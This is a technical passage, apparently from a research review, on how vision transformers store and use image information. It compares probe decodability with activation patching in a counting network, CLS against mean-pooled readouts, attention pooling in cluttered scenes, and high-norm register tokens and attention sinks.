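
In the early blocks, probes did poorly on all three kinds of token. Patching the rectangle still changed the answer, because its patches carried the information that an object was there. If $o_i$ is 1 when there is an object at place $i$ and 0 otherwise, the count is

$$c = \sum_i o_i$$

Changing any one $o_i$ changes the count by one, but knowing that a particular $o_i$ is 1 gives almost no information about the total. A token can therefore causally affect the count even if no probe could decode the count from that token.

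### Middle blocks: a shared object shifts the count

In the middle blocks, swapping the square's token between the two images changed the model's answer for each image to the other image's count. Both images contain the square, so the token must have carried information about the rest of the image.

Probes on object patches improved steadily through these blocks but remained weak. By contrast, probe accuracy on the CLS token rose sharply to above 90%, but patching the CLS token did not change the answer.

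Images with more objects give a better idea of what the object tokens carry. In each case below, Huang and Chang removed some objects from an image and then copied tokens from the full image into the reduced one:

| Full image | Reduced image | Tokens copied | Answer after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle and two squares (3) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle | 2 in blocks 8–9, never 3 |
| Rectangle and two squares (3) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle and one square | 2 at most |
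| Rectangle and two squares (3) | Two squares (2) | Both squares | 3 in blocks 7–10 |
| Rectangle and three squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle | 2 in blocks 7–9, then 1 |
| Rectangle and three squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle and one square | 3 in blocks 7–8, 2 in block 9, then 1 |
| Rectangle and three squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle and any two squares | Never 4 |

When the copied tokens belonged only to objects that both images shared, the answer rose by exactly one, whether the full image had one more object or three more. The two-object example therefore makes the transfer look more precise than it is. The answer changes from 1 to 2, which matches the source image's count, but this would also happen if the token carried only a rough signal that there are other objects. Huang and Chang likewise conclude that object tokens in the middle blocks hold inaccurate information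 about the count.

The probe may also understate what these tokens hold, because it is scored only on exact answers. If a token's state narrowed the count to three neighbouring values, a probe would pick the right one about a third of the time, but swapping that state could still push the answer up or down. The probe also had only about 750 training images. That was enough in the late blocks, where the same kind of probe exceeded 90% accuracy, but it may have been too few to detect a fainter pattern.

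### Final blocks: readable patches with no effect

In the final blocks, probes read the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Part of this result was inevitable. The classifier reads only the CLS token after block 12, so patching that token at that point must transfer the whole answer, and patching any other token can't change it.

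We can learn about the network only from the results in slightly earlier blocks. In the four-object example, the rectangle's token had lost its effect by block 10, two blocks before the architecture forced it to.

### Four combinations of decodable and causal

The findings fill all four cells of a table:

| | Patching changes the count | Patching doesn't change the count |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe reads the count well** | CLS token in the final blocks | CLS token in the middle blocks; object patches in the final blocks |
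| **Probe reads the count poorly** | Object patches in the early and middle blocks | CLS token in the early blocks |

The top-left cell is the simplest. The CLS token holds the count, and the classifier reads it from there.

The two entries in the top-right cell need different explanations. If a researcher replaces the CLS token in block 7, the updates from blocks 8–12 still come from the target image's patches and can outweigh the replacement. Changes to the object patches in the final blocks may come too late, after the CLS token has already received the relevant information from them.

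In the bottom-left cell, the object patches supply information that goes into the answer. Early on, each patch encodes its own object, and in the middle blocks it also carries a rough signal about the other objects. In the bottom-right cell, the CLS token has collected little information so far.

This split also appears outside vision. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* examines transformers trained on strings of balanced brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth, the distance between brackets and the bracket due to close next, but these signals differed in their causal roles.

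### Has the CLS token finished reading, or are there other copies?

Huang and Chang suggest that attention moves information from the object tokens into the CLS token in the middle blocks, and that this transfer is finished by the final blocks. They call this account preliminary. Its weakest point is the inference that, because patching a particular object has no effect, the CLS token no longer takes in information from the patches.

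Background patches also contain a readable count by the final blocks. If a researcher replaces one square's token in block 10, the other 48 patch tokens still carry the target image's count, and the CLS token could be getting the count from them. Patching all 49 tokens at once would show whether it is. If the answer still didn't change, the CLS token would already have the count by block 10.

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on three models that use a vision transformer to supply image information to a language model. They asked the models questions about scatter plots, including how many points there were. Inside the vision transformer, they swapped token representations between two plots, either for the patches that contained points, for all the other tokens, or for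 the whole layer.

At the earliest layer, swapping the patches that contained points always transferred the answer. In deeper layers, these patches became less important relative to the whole layer, while the other tokens stayed as important or became more so. Swapping the whole layer consistently worked better than swapping either group alone. A null result from swapping one object's patches is therefore poor evidence that the layer's patch tokens no longer matter. However, the comparison can't show when the counting network stops using the patch tokens, because its language model uses them after the vision transformer has finished.

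Other work on such models also suggests that tokens outside an object carry copies of information about it. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained probes on object tokens to predict an object's place in a row or column of three. The probes also worked on background tokens, in strips aligned with each object. When they strengthened this order signal across all image tokens, the models corrected up to 55% of their earlier errors on photographs with several objects, so the signal affects the answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) similarly reports that patching a single position fails in vision-language models because many image tokens share the visual information, but patching the full sequence works.

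*Counting Circuits* (2026) offers some support for Huang and Chang's account. It patched all image tokens at once in the language-model part of vision-language models, using 100 pairs of images with black dots. The image tokens strongly affected the count until about layer 15. Their effect then dropped sharply, while the effect of the last prompt token rose and peaked at layer 23. Redundant copies among the image tokens can't explain this drop, because the experiment replaced every image token. The last prompt token plays much the same role as the CLS token, so a real handover from many tokens to one is also plausible in the counting network, although the single-object experiments don't establish it.

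A different control for the CLS token in the middle blocks would be to replace it in block 7 and then prevent it from attending to the patch tokens in blocks 8–12. If the answer then followed the replacement, the CLS token would already have held a usable count that later updates normally outweigh. If it didn't, the probe would have found a count in a format that the later blocks can't turn into an answer without the patches.

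### From counting to object classes

A single patch can contain good evidence of an object's class, as stripes do for a zebra, and that evidence is available to both a probe and the model. Counts are different because no single black square contains evidence that there are seven objects. The table's combination of weak decoding and strong causal effect may therefore be much rarer for classes than for counts.

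The counting network is also unusually simple. It learned from two black shapes on an empty grid, and all the results come from one trained copy. Photographs contain partial objects and informative backgrounds, so a network trained on them may spread information differently. Even for counting, the pattern varies between models. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) took a vision transformer's output tokens at the positions of chosen black stones and replaced them with background tokens. Replacing three stones lowered the model's count by exactly three every time.

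That paper had also trained probes that recovered the total from the vision transformer, and it concludes that the number features they found are the true inputs to the model's counting. The experiment clearly shows that the tokens have a causal effect, but it doesn't show that the total found by the probes has one. A loss of exactly one per stone would be expected if each token encoded only its own stone and the language model added them up.

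Evidence from outside counting tasks supports the CLS token's influence in late layers better than it supports the patch tokens' inactivity there. *Lab Note* points out that shuffling the CLS token between ImageNet photographs gave a similar result. But Lu and colleagues could still change CLIP's image matching by replacing a few patch tokens in its final layers, so patch tokens are not always inactive that late.

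### Probe scores and token removal on ImageNet

Vilas and colleagues tested whether the model uses the class information that a probe can decode from its tokens, using ImageNet classes. They scored each token of their ViT-B/32 by how highly its ten-image probe ranked the correct class. They then removed tokens gradually, starting with the lowest-scoring in one run and the highest-scoring in the other, and measured the model's accuracy after each step.

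If the scores identify the tokens that matter, accuracy should stay high in the first run and fall quickly in the second. The area under the accuracy curve summarises each run and is roughly the average accuracy over the whole removal.

For comparison, Vilas and colleagues scored tokens with the model's own classifier. They applied it to the CLS token after each block $b$ and computed the loss $\ell^b$ for the correct class. They then calculated how much this loss would fall if the CLS token paid slightly more attention to patch token $i$, and added the results over blocks and heads:

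$$s_i = -\sum_b\sum_h \frac{\partial \ell^b}{\partial a_i^{b,h}}$$

Here $a_i^{b,h}$ is the attention weight that the CLS token gives patch token $i$ in head $h$ of block $b$. The resulting scores did almost as well as an established method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf:

| Method | Area when the least important tokens go first (higher is better) | Area when the most important tokens go first (lower is better) |
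|---|---|---|
| Vilas and colleagues | 83.63% | 41.28% |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 84.54% | 39.29% |

Removing up to 60% of the tokens, starting with the lowest $s_i$, did not reduce the model's accuracy. The probe scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered, even though in some inner layers the probes identified the class more accurately than class projection did.

Vilas and colleagues count this as an advantage of their framework over probes, but their scores $s_i$ measure how a patch token would affect the CLS token, whereas a probe uses only the patch token itself. A fairer test would compare probes with plain class projection, by removing tokens in order of their own class-projection scores. Plain class projection might do no better than probes, especially since *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) found that in some models the maps made by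 decoding patch tokens are inverted or unrelated to what the image shows.

Removing a token also tests something different from patching its late state. Suppose a grass token has copied "zebra" from the animal by block 10. A probe will give it a high score, but removing the grass patch at the input may not reduce accuracy, because the animal is still there. This may also be why a model in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* kept its accuracy when up to 70% of its patches were removed, starting with those most similar to CLS. Patching in the grass token's block 10 state from another photograph would show whether the model uses the copy.

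## What changes when the model averages its patch tokens instead of using a CLS token?

If a model averages its patch tokens and then applies a linear classifier, its prediction is exactly the sum of one contribution from each final patch token. The loss also acts directly on these tokens, so their content may differ from that of the patch tokens in a CLS model.

### The prediction as a sum over tokens

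Let $z_i$ be the final normalised state of patch token $i$ and $E$ the classifier's matrix. The classifier's scores for the classes, called logits, are

$$E\bar z = E\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E z_i$$

plus a constant that doesn't depend on the image. The logits of the average token are therefore the average of the logits that the tokens would produce one by one. $Ez_i$ is the class projection of token $i$, so in a mean-pooled model the projection of a final token, divided by $N$, is exactly what that token adds to the prediction.

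Here is a simplified example with four patch tokens and two classes:

| Patch shows | Zebra logit | Horse logit | Contribution to zebra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 8 | 2 | +1.50 |
| A leg | 3 | 4 | −0.25 |
| Grass | 2 | 3 | −0.25 |
| Sky | 1 | 2 | −0.25 |
| Average (or total lead) | 3.5 | 2.75 | +0.75 |

The model correctly answers "zebra", although three of the four tokens favour "horse".

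Suppose the last block had mixed the tokens so that each held the average of these four states. Every token would have logits of 3.5 and 2.75. The prediction would stay the same and the stripes would still be in only one patch, but the sky token would now contribute a quarter of zebra's lead. We can therefore use the sum to measure what each final token adds, but not to trace which patch the information came from.

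Whether the sum is exact also depends on the readout. Some models normalise the average instead of the separate tokens, so the contributions share a scaling factor that depends on all the tokens, and changing one token rescales the rest. If the classifier has a hidden layer, its output is no longer a sum of separate token contributions. *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k* used such a classifier by default, but a linear one did about as well (79.8% against 80.0% after 300 epochs), so a model can have the exact sum with little loss of accuracy.

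The gradient of the loss has an equally simple form. With $p$ for the predicted probabilities and $y$ for the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others),

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{N}E^\top(p-y).$$

With a CLS readout, the final patch tokens receive no gradient from the loss, whereas with mean pooling they all receive the same gradient, whether they cover stripes or sky. This gradient depends only on the prediction made from the average. Once that prediction is confident and correct, $p-y$ is close to zero, and so is the gradient for every token, including any that still favour "horse". The loss can therefore be low even if some patch tokens don't identify the class.

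### Accuracy with each readout

Dosovitskiy and colleagues first tried mean pooling in 2020, and it performed very poorly. They traced the whole difference to the learning rate. With a suitable rate for each, mean pooling and the CLS token worked similarly well. Raghu and colleagues accordingly trained their mean-pooled ViT-B/32 with a lower initial learning rate than the CLS version. When they probed each model through its own readout, the two performed very similarly. *Scaling Vision Transformers* also found little difference between a CLS token, mean pooling and a learned attention pool, and chose the attention pool because it was the most expressive.

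In *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k*, a small model trained only on ImageNet was more accurate with mean pooling than with a CLS token, by 1.5 percentage points after 90 epochs (76.5% vs. 75.0%) and by 1.8 after 300. The paper lists a single learning rate and doesn't mention retuning it for the CLS version, so some of the gap may come from the learning-rate problem that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already found.

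*Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) reports that replacing the CLS token with mean pooling slightly improved ordinary accuracy and greatly improved accuracy on adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to cause errors. The paper attributes both gains to translation invariance, meaning that an object's position matters less. Averaging ignores token order, but it doesn't guarantee this invariance because position embeddings can still make the tokens' contents depend on position.

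A CLS model and a mean-pooled model can reach similar accuracy with different patch tokens. The CLS model can keep local detail in its patch tokens and combine it in the CLS token, whereas in the mean-pooled model the average of the patch tokens has to be useful to the classifier.

### Single tokens in mean-pooled models

Raghu and colleagues trained a probe on only the first patch token of their mean-pooled model. This token comes from the edge of the image, where the main object is often absent. The probe did very poorly in the early blocks but improved in the later ones, and in the last block it nearly matched a probe on the average of all tokens. The researchers conclude that the tokens become largely interchangeable late in this model.

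The late tokens also matched their own input patches less closely than in the CLS model. Both results are consistent with image-level information spreading to all positions and displacing some local detail. However, tokens with nearly equal class-probe accuracy can still differ in information the probe doesn't use.

Vilas and colleagues found less class information in the patch tokens of a mean-pooled ViT-B/16 than in those of a CLS model of the same size:

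| ViT-B/16 readout | Patch tokens in which the correct class ranks first | Images with at least one such token | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| Mean pooling | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |

If all the tokens in an image gave the same prediction, the three figures in each row would be nearly equal. They are far apart for the mean-pooled model, so tokens in the same image often predict different classes. This model has fewer correct tokens than the CLS model, but they are spread over more images.

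The MLP layers' influence on the top-ranked class peaked in the final block of the mean-pooled model, but shortly before the final block in the CLS models. This is consistent with the gradient reaching the final MLP's updates to patch tokens only under mean pooling.

The vectors that the mean-pooled model's MLP layers add to a token also matched individual classes less closely than those in the CLS models. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the mean-pooled model may spread its representation of a class over many of these vectors. If so, a single vector may contain too little of that representation to rank the class first, even though the vectors together give the right answer.

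### Why projection and probes disagree

Raghu and colleagues found that single patch tokens classified images better in a mean-pooled model than in a CLS model, and Vilas and colleagues found the reverse. A plausible reason is that mean pooling lets individual tokens depart from the average at no cost. Write each token as

$$z_i = \bar z + d_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i = 0.$$

The deviations $d_i$ cancel in the average, so they don't affect the prediction, but they do affect class projection because $Ez_i = E\bar z + Ed_i$. In the zebra example, the sky token's deviation is −2.5 for zebra and −0.75 for horse, which is enough to rank horse first in that token.

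A probe can learn to ignore such deviations. Raghu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position, so if the corner token always carries the same extra pattern, its probe can compensate. Class projection can't compensate because it applies the same classifier at every position. It could therefore rank the wrong class first for a token that contains nearly everything the average contains.

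The CLS model's classifier has to predict the class from the CLS token alone. Because the last block applies the same weights to every token, many patch tokens may end up with a complete class prediction too. A mean-pooled model only needs the average of its patch tokens to give the right class. This would explain why a loss that acts directly on the patch tokens can leave fewer of them ranking the correct class first.

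Some of the disagreement may instead come from differences between the networks. Raghu and colleagues compared two ViT-B/32 models, both trained on JFT-300M. Vilas and colleagues used ViT-B/16 models, and don't say what data the mean-pooled one was trained on or whether it normalises the tokens before or after averaging. If it normalises only the average, applying the classifier to separate tokens gives it inputs on a scale it wasn't trained on.

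Running both methods on the same pair of models would distinguish between these explanations. It would also help to subtract each position's average deviation before applying class projection. If the share of correct tokens then rose from 52% to near the model's accuracy, fixed differences between positions would explain most of the gap.

### Averaging patch tokens in models trained for another readout

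When Raghu and colleagues averaged the tokens of their CLS model, accuracy levelled off in the last several blocks. They infer that the CLS token plays a crucial part in gathering information in those blocks.

The missing gradient can't explain the whole plateau, because only the final patch states lack a gradient and earlier ones still receive it. But the earlier states don't need to form a useful average, because the CLS token can weight some patch tokens more than others and use different heads to extract different parts of their content. Patch tokens can therefore remain useful to the CLS token after their average stops improving.

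How much averaging hurts performance depends on the training method, as the bird-species results for DINOv2 and a supervised model showed. For masked autoencoders, whose loss acts on local content, *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* tested a readout that learns an order for the patches and weights them by their place in it. This readout reached 70.33% on ImageNet, 5.55 points above the best result with a fixed order. Some of the information in these patch tokens is therefore easier to extract when the readout doesn't treat all positions the same.

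### The CLS token's falling share of attention

More recently, Krishna Kumar (2025) argued in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* that high-performing models shift from the CLS token to the patch tokens even when the readout stays the same. He analysed pretrained small, base and large models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For each block, he averaged the attention weights over heads and computed the CLS token's centrality. Centrality is the share of time a walker would spend on the CLS token in the long run if it jumped from token to token with probabilities equal to these weights.

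In the ViT-B/16, it fell from 0.502 in block 1 to 0.004 in block 12. Krishna Kumar reads this as the model bypassing the CLS token in favour of a "distributed consensus among patch tokens". The same study also trained probes on the CLS token, and their accuracy rose as centrality fell:

| Block of ViT-B/16 | CLS centrality | Accuracy of a probe on the CLS token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.502 | 2.26% |
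| 5 | 0.305 | 26.44% |
| 7 | 0.099 | 38.28% |
| 9 | 0.007 | 60.40% |
| 12 | 0.004 | 84.20% |

The two trends are compatible because the walker jumps from the token that receives information to the token that supplies it. Centrality measures how much other tokens attend to the CLS token, directly or through intermediate tokens, and barely reflects how much the CLS token collects from the patches. In block 1, the CLS token has high centrality even though its state is still the same for every image. By block 12, its centrality is about 0.005 (1/197), the share each of the 197 tokens would have if attention were uniform, but a probe can predict the class from its state for most images.

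We would expect low centrality in late blocks if patch tokens no longer depended on the CLS token while the CLS token was reading from them. Low centrality can't show that the model bypasses the CLS token in its prediction, because in a model with a CLS readout, the classifier receives only the CLS token.

Krishna Kumar also associates lower centrality with better performance, but performance here mostly means how evenly the classes' average states are spaced. The base model did best on this measure, while the large model had the most accurate final probe (85.52%). The paper gives two sets of spacing values, and the large model ranks last in one and the small model in the other. Krishna Kumar compared only three model sizes, without changing their training, and describes the claims as correlational. None of the models used mean pooling, so the results can't show that averaging would have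 worked better.

### Combined readouts and learned attention pools

A model can use the CLS token and the patch average together. If a linear classifier receives the two concatenated, the logits are $E_c z^0 + E_p\bar z$, where $z^0$ is the final CLS state and $\bar z$ is the patch average, so the logits split exactly into a contribution from each. Training the whole network with this readout sends gradients to each final patch token through $E_p/N$, while training only the classifier, as in a probe, leaves the patch tokens unchanged. The DINOv2 classifier in *Lab Note* relied partly on the patch average, but a classifier trained on the CLS token alone might not have needed it.

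With one head, a learned attention pool computes

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i V z_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot Kz_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot Kz_j)},$$

where $q$ is a learned query and $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices. A linear classifier applied to $y$ still gives a sum over tokens, but each token's contribution now depends on the others through the weights. The loss also reaches a token in two ways, through its content and through its weight. Some pools, such as V-JEPA's, add an MLP after the weighted sum, and the contributions then no longer add up exactly.

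*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares attention-based ways to pool patch tokens from frozen networks. The method it proposes removes the key projection $K$ and learns several queries that act directly on the patch tokens. This method consistently outperformed standard linear probes, which typically use a single vector such as the CLS token. Queries whose attention was more concentrated on the object also contributed more to accuracy. These results suggest that useful class information is spread unevenly over the patch tokens of many pretrained models, so averaging them with equal weights can hide some of it.

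### What averaging discards in a cluttered image

In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested how much information averaging can hide. They froze SigLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with text, and changed only the readout of its 729 final patch tokens. Each artificial image contained a small target among 10 to 50 other objects. The target was a circle or an upright triangle in one of three colours, and a classifier had to name its colour and shape.

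To make guessing from the overall scene harder, they edited each test image by swapping the target's colour or shape with that of another object. The edit changes the right answer but leaves the total number of objects of each colour and shape the same. A readout succeeded only if the classifier was right on both the original and the edited image:

| Readout | Both artificial images correct | Both questions about a photograph correct |
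|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| SigLIP's own summary vector | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Attention pool trained for the task | 93.5% | 17.0% |
| Average over the marked target region | 99.3% | 33.0% |
| Chance | 2.8% | 1.0% |

When the target appeared alone, every readout classified at least 99.6% of images correctly. When the scene was cluttered, the trained attention pool recovered most of the information about it from the same frozen states, so that information was still in the patch tokens.

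Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the failure to dilution. If an edit changes $M$ of the $N$ patch tokens and leaves the rest nearly the same, the average moves by only $M/N$ of the mean change in those tokens. A target here is about 28 pixels wide and each patch is 14 pixels wide, so an edit changes at most about 9 of the 729 tokens, or 1.2%.

A classifier could make up for a small signal by using larger weights if nothing else changed. The trouble is that the other objects change the average too. Suppose that each of the $M$ target tokens carries a signal $s$ and that every token has independent noise of size $\sigma$. The ratio of signal to noise is then

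$$\text{mean pooling: } \frac{M}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{s}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{target tokens only: } \sqrt M\cdot\frac{s}{\sigma}.$$

With 9 target tokens out of 729, these are 0.33 and 3 times $s/\sigma$. If all 729 tokens carried the signal, averaging would raise the ratio to 27 times $s/\sigma$. Averaging therefore makes it easier to detect image-level information that most tokens share, but harder to detect a detail that only a few contain.

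The measurements fit this account. Irrelevant changes to the scene moved the patch average 7 to 15 times as much as changes to the target, and this ratio grew with the number of objects. With the trained attention pool, the ratio stayed near 0.3. The classifier that used the patch average also seemed to rely on what was common in the scene. Increasing the number of decoys with the target's shape from one to three raised its accuracy by 28.4 percentage points, while the same increase in decoys with the other possible target shape lowered it by 24.9 points.

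Attention pooling alone doesn't solve the problem. SigLIP's summary vector also comes from a learned attention pool, and it failed just as badly. Its query was trained to summarise images for matching with text, whereas the successful pool was trained to find these targets.

For the photographs, the questions came in pairs about the colours of two objects of the same kind. The successful pool's attention weights depended on the question, and most of the weight fell on about five patches. The 33.0% for the marked region is harder to interpret because the main text describes it as an average over the region's existing tokens, while the appendix says the input was an enlarged crop of the object. Encoding a crop would produce new tokens, so the figure may overstate what the original tokens contained.

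None of the three encoders in the study (SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and CLIP) was trained with mean pooling. A network trained that way could learn to spread the target's colour and shape across many patch tokens before averaging, as Raghu and colleagues' model seems to do with the class in its late layers. It is still unknown whether training can do this for one small object among fifty, but the same test on a mean-pooled network could answer that.

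## Which tokens other than the CLS token store image-level information?

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that in many large vision transformers, the final states of a few patch tokens have a norm (vector length) about ten times that of the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 blocks, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150.

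These high-norm tokens mostly occur in plain background, such as sky. Their input patches closely resemble the four neighbouring patches, so the network loses little information by discarding their content. Darcet and colleagues propose that large models learn to recognise these redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

### What a high-norm token contains

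High-norm patch tokens hold less local information than ordinary ones. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on both kinds. A probe that predicted a token's position in the image was right for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of high-norm ones. Another probe, which reconstructed the patch's pixels, had a larger error on high-norm tokens (25.23, against 18.38 on ordinary ones).

For image-level information, they picked one token at random from each image and trained a classifier on it:

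| What the classifier predicts | CLS token | High-norm token | Ordinary patch token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class | 86.0% | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| Aircraft model | 87.3% | 79.1% | 17.1% |
| Bird species | 91.3% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Car model | 91.5% | 85.2% | 10.8% |
| Pet breed | 96.9% | 94.1% | 47.8% |

The gap between high-norm and ordinary tokens is much larger for fine distinctions than on ImageNet, where it is only 3.2 points. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a wider gap on ImageNet with the Large DINOv2 model. A high-norm token scored 84.5%, a token from the centre of the image 73.3% and the CLS token 85.6%. The two studies used different model sizes and chose their ordinary tokens differently, but this may not explain why their figures for high-norm tokens are so far apart. In both studies, the CLS token scored highest,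 followed by high-norm tokens and then ordinary ones.

The definition of "high-norm" also varies. Darcet and colleagues set the cutoff at 150 because the norms fell into two separate groups, whereas *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the top 2% of each model's tokens. By the second definition, every model has high-norm tokens, even if none of its tokens has an unusual norm.

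### Where they arise

Darcet and colleagues examined six sizes of DINOv2 and found high-norm tokens only in the three largest (Large, Huge and giant), and only after the first third of training. They also found them in Base versions of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DeiT-III (a model trained with labels), so size alone doesn't explain them. The original DINO had none, and Lu and colleagues report none in a Large masked autoencoder. Darcet and colleagues could not determine which aspects of training produce them.

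Jiang and colleagues traced the high-norm tokens to particular MLP layers. In a 12-block OpenCLIP model, the largest patch norms jumped after the MLP of block 7. Fewer than ten of that MLP's neurons (single numbers in its hidden layer) were consistently very active on the patches that became high-norm. Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons and found similar ones in DINOv2.

The MLP can enlarge a token's state, but any image-level information has to arrive through attention. In CLIP ViT-L/14, Lu and colleagues found that the MLPs of blocks 12 and 13 do most of the enlarging, while attention in blocks 10 and 11 determines which tokens grow. In those two earlier blocks, several candidate tokens suppress one another, and the ones with a small lead go on to grow.

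The winning tokens attend strongly to the CLS token in blocks 10 and 11. Some of their image-level information may therefore come from the CLS token, although we can't tell how much from attention weights alone.

| Model | Number of blocks | Where high-norm tokens appear |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant (Darcet and colleagues) | 40 | Around block 15 |
| DINOv2 Large (Jiang and colleagues) | 24 | Block 18 |
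| CLIP ViT-L/14 (Lu and colleagues) | 24 | Blocks 12–13 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 (Jiang and colleagues) | 12 | Block 7 |

### Register tokens, with and without retraining

Darcet and colleagues fixed this by adding register tokens, which give the model somewhere else to put this information. Registers are learned vectors like the CLS token, but the model discards them at the end. Models trained with registers no longer formed high-norm patch tokens, and the registers had the large norms instead.

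Adding a register also moved class information from the high-norm patch tokens to the register. Without registers, a probe that classified aircraft models reached 73.3% accuracy on high-norm patch tokens and 15.5% on ordinary ones. In a model with one register, it reached 71.1% on the register and 14.5% on the patch tokens. Ordinary patch tokens therefore gained no class information, and their local information hardly changed in a similar comparison.

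One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, though Darcet and colleagues used four in most experiments. In DINOv2, registers raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%. They helped far more with finding objects without labels, raising the score on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 35.3 to 55.4.

Jiang and colleagues got much of this benefit without retraining. They added a token made of zeros to a trained model. For each register neuron, they found its highest activation on any token, copied that value to the added token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The added token became high-norm and the patch tokens did not. A probe on the added token reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as a probe on the original high-norm tokens. Applying the procedure to random neurons had little effect, even when those neurons were given the register neurons' high activations.

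The same procedure can move high norms onto any patch, so it can test whether a token loses its local content when it becomes high-norm. Writing in an image easily misleads CLIP, which may classify a mug with "dog" written on it as a dog. Such attacks worked on 50.5% of images, but on only 7.5% after Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches with text. Painting over the text in the image had nearly the same effect (7.6%). This is stronger evidence than the probe results because it shows that the model can no longer use what those patches contained.

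### Storage or attention sink

A high-norm token can matter to the model even if the model never uses image-level information from it. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must distribute its weight even when no token contains information useful to it. If a token attracts that weight but has a small value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the receiving token. Researchers call a token that draws a large share of attention an attention sink, and it could absorb attention this way with the same content for every image.

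Several results suggest that high-norm tokens serve this purpose. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without moving their activations to another token, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20%. They report that the model needs the high activations either in a token or as an attention bias. This bias is the constant extra key and value that also fixed Marouani and colleagues' late-CLS design, and because it is constant, it can't store anything about a particular image. Lu and colleagues also found that once these tokens had formed in CLIP, their value vectors were much smaller than average.

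High-norm tokens could still store image-level information even when they look almost identical across images. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, compared the largest register in DINOv2 giant between images and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9989, where 1 means the same direction. But a few huge numbers dominate this measure. The vectors (1000, 3, −2) and (1000, −3, 2) have a cosine similarity above 0.9999, although two of their three numbers have opposite signs. Layer normalisation scales down the huge dimensions before attention, so later layers can still use the differences in the other dimensions.

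### What the CLS token reads in the last block

Lappe and Giese tested whether the CLS token actually takes information from registers. They questioned the common assumption that the model's global representation, the final CLS token, is a weighted average of local patch features. With registers, the output of the last attention layer for the CLS token has two parts:

$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

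Here $a$ stands for the CLS token's attention weights and $v$ for the value vectors. Lappe and Giese computed both parts on COCO photographs for four DINOv2 models with registers, which range from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters.

In the Small and Base models, the CLS token attended mostly to patches. In the Large and giant models, it attended more to the registers, though this varied greatly between images in the giant model. Lappe and Giese separated the patch and register parts of the attention output by setting the attention weights on other tokens to zero, then used CKA to compare each part with the full output. The patch part matched the full output almost perfectly in the two smaller models. This match was much worse in the larger models, and in the giant model the register part matched better. For one example image, the patch part was essentially unrelated to the full output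 (cosine similarity −0.0092), though most images were less extreme.

They also trained a classifier on the full output, with one image per ImageNet class, and applied it to each part separately. It did poorly on the patch part in the Large and giant models. This is weaker evidence than the CKA comparison. A classifier trained on the sum of two parts may fail on one just because the other is missing, even if the missing part is the same for every image. CKA subtracts the average over images first, so a missing constant doesn't affect it.

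In models without registers, the CLS token can store image-level information itself. Each block adds an update to the CLS token's old state, so information it collected earlier can reach the output without passing through the last attention layer. Lappe and Giese compared the length of this old state with that of the patches' contribution in the original DINOv2 models. In the giant model, the old state dominated, and the CLS token approached its final state gradually over the blocks. In the three smaller models, it changed abruptly in the last block. The finding that the CLS token reads from the patches very late in 12-block models may therefore not hold in a 40-block model.

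These tests cover only the last attention layer. The image information in the registers and the CLS token ultimately came from the patches, but in the larger models much of it left the patch tokens before the last block. Lappe and Giese suggest that very large models have enough capacity to finish summarizing the image early, but they didn't test this explanation.

### Why masking sinks can help and pruning them can hurt

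CLIP performed better when Lu and colleagues replaced its high-norm tokens, or sinks, with ordinary tokens in the final blocks. If the CLS token depended on these sinks, replacing them should have made performance worse. The model got about two percentage points better at finding the image that matched a caption. Its score for finding the caption that matched an image rose from 56.06% to 57.74%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 75.96% to 76.26%. In DINOv2 Large, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 78.62% after the same replacement. Lu and colleagues attribute the gains to sinks drawing the CLS token's attention away from more informative patches.

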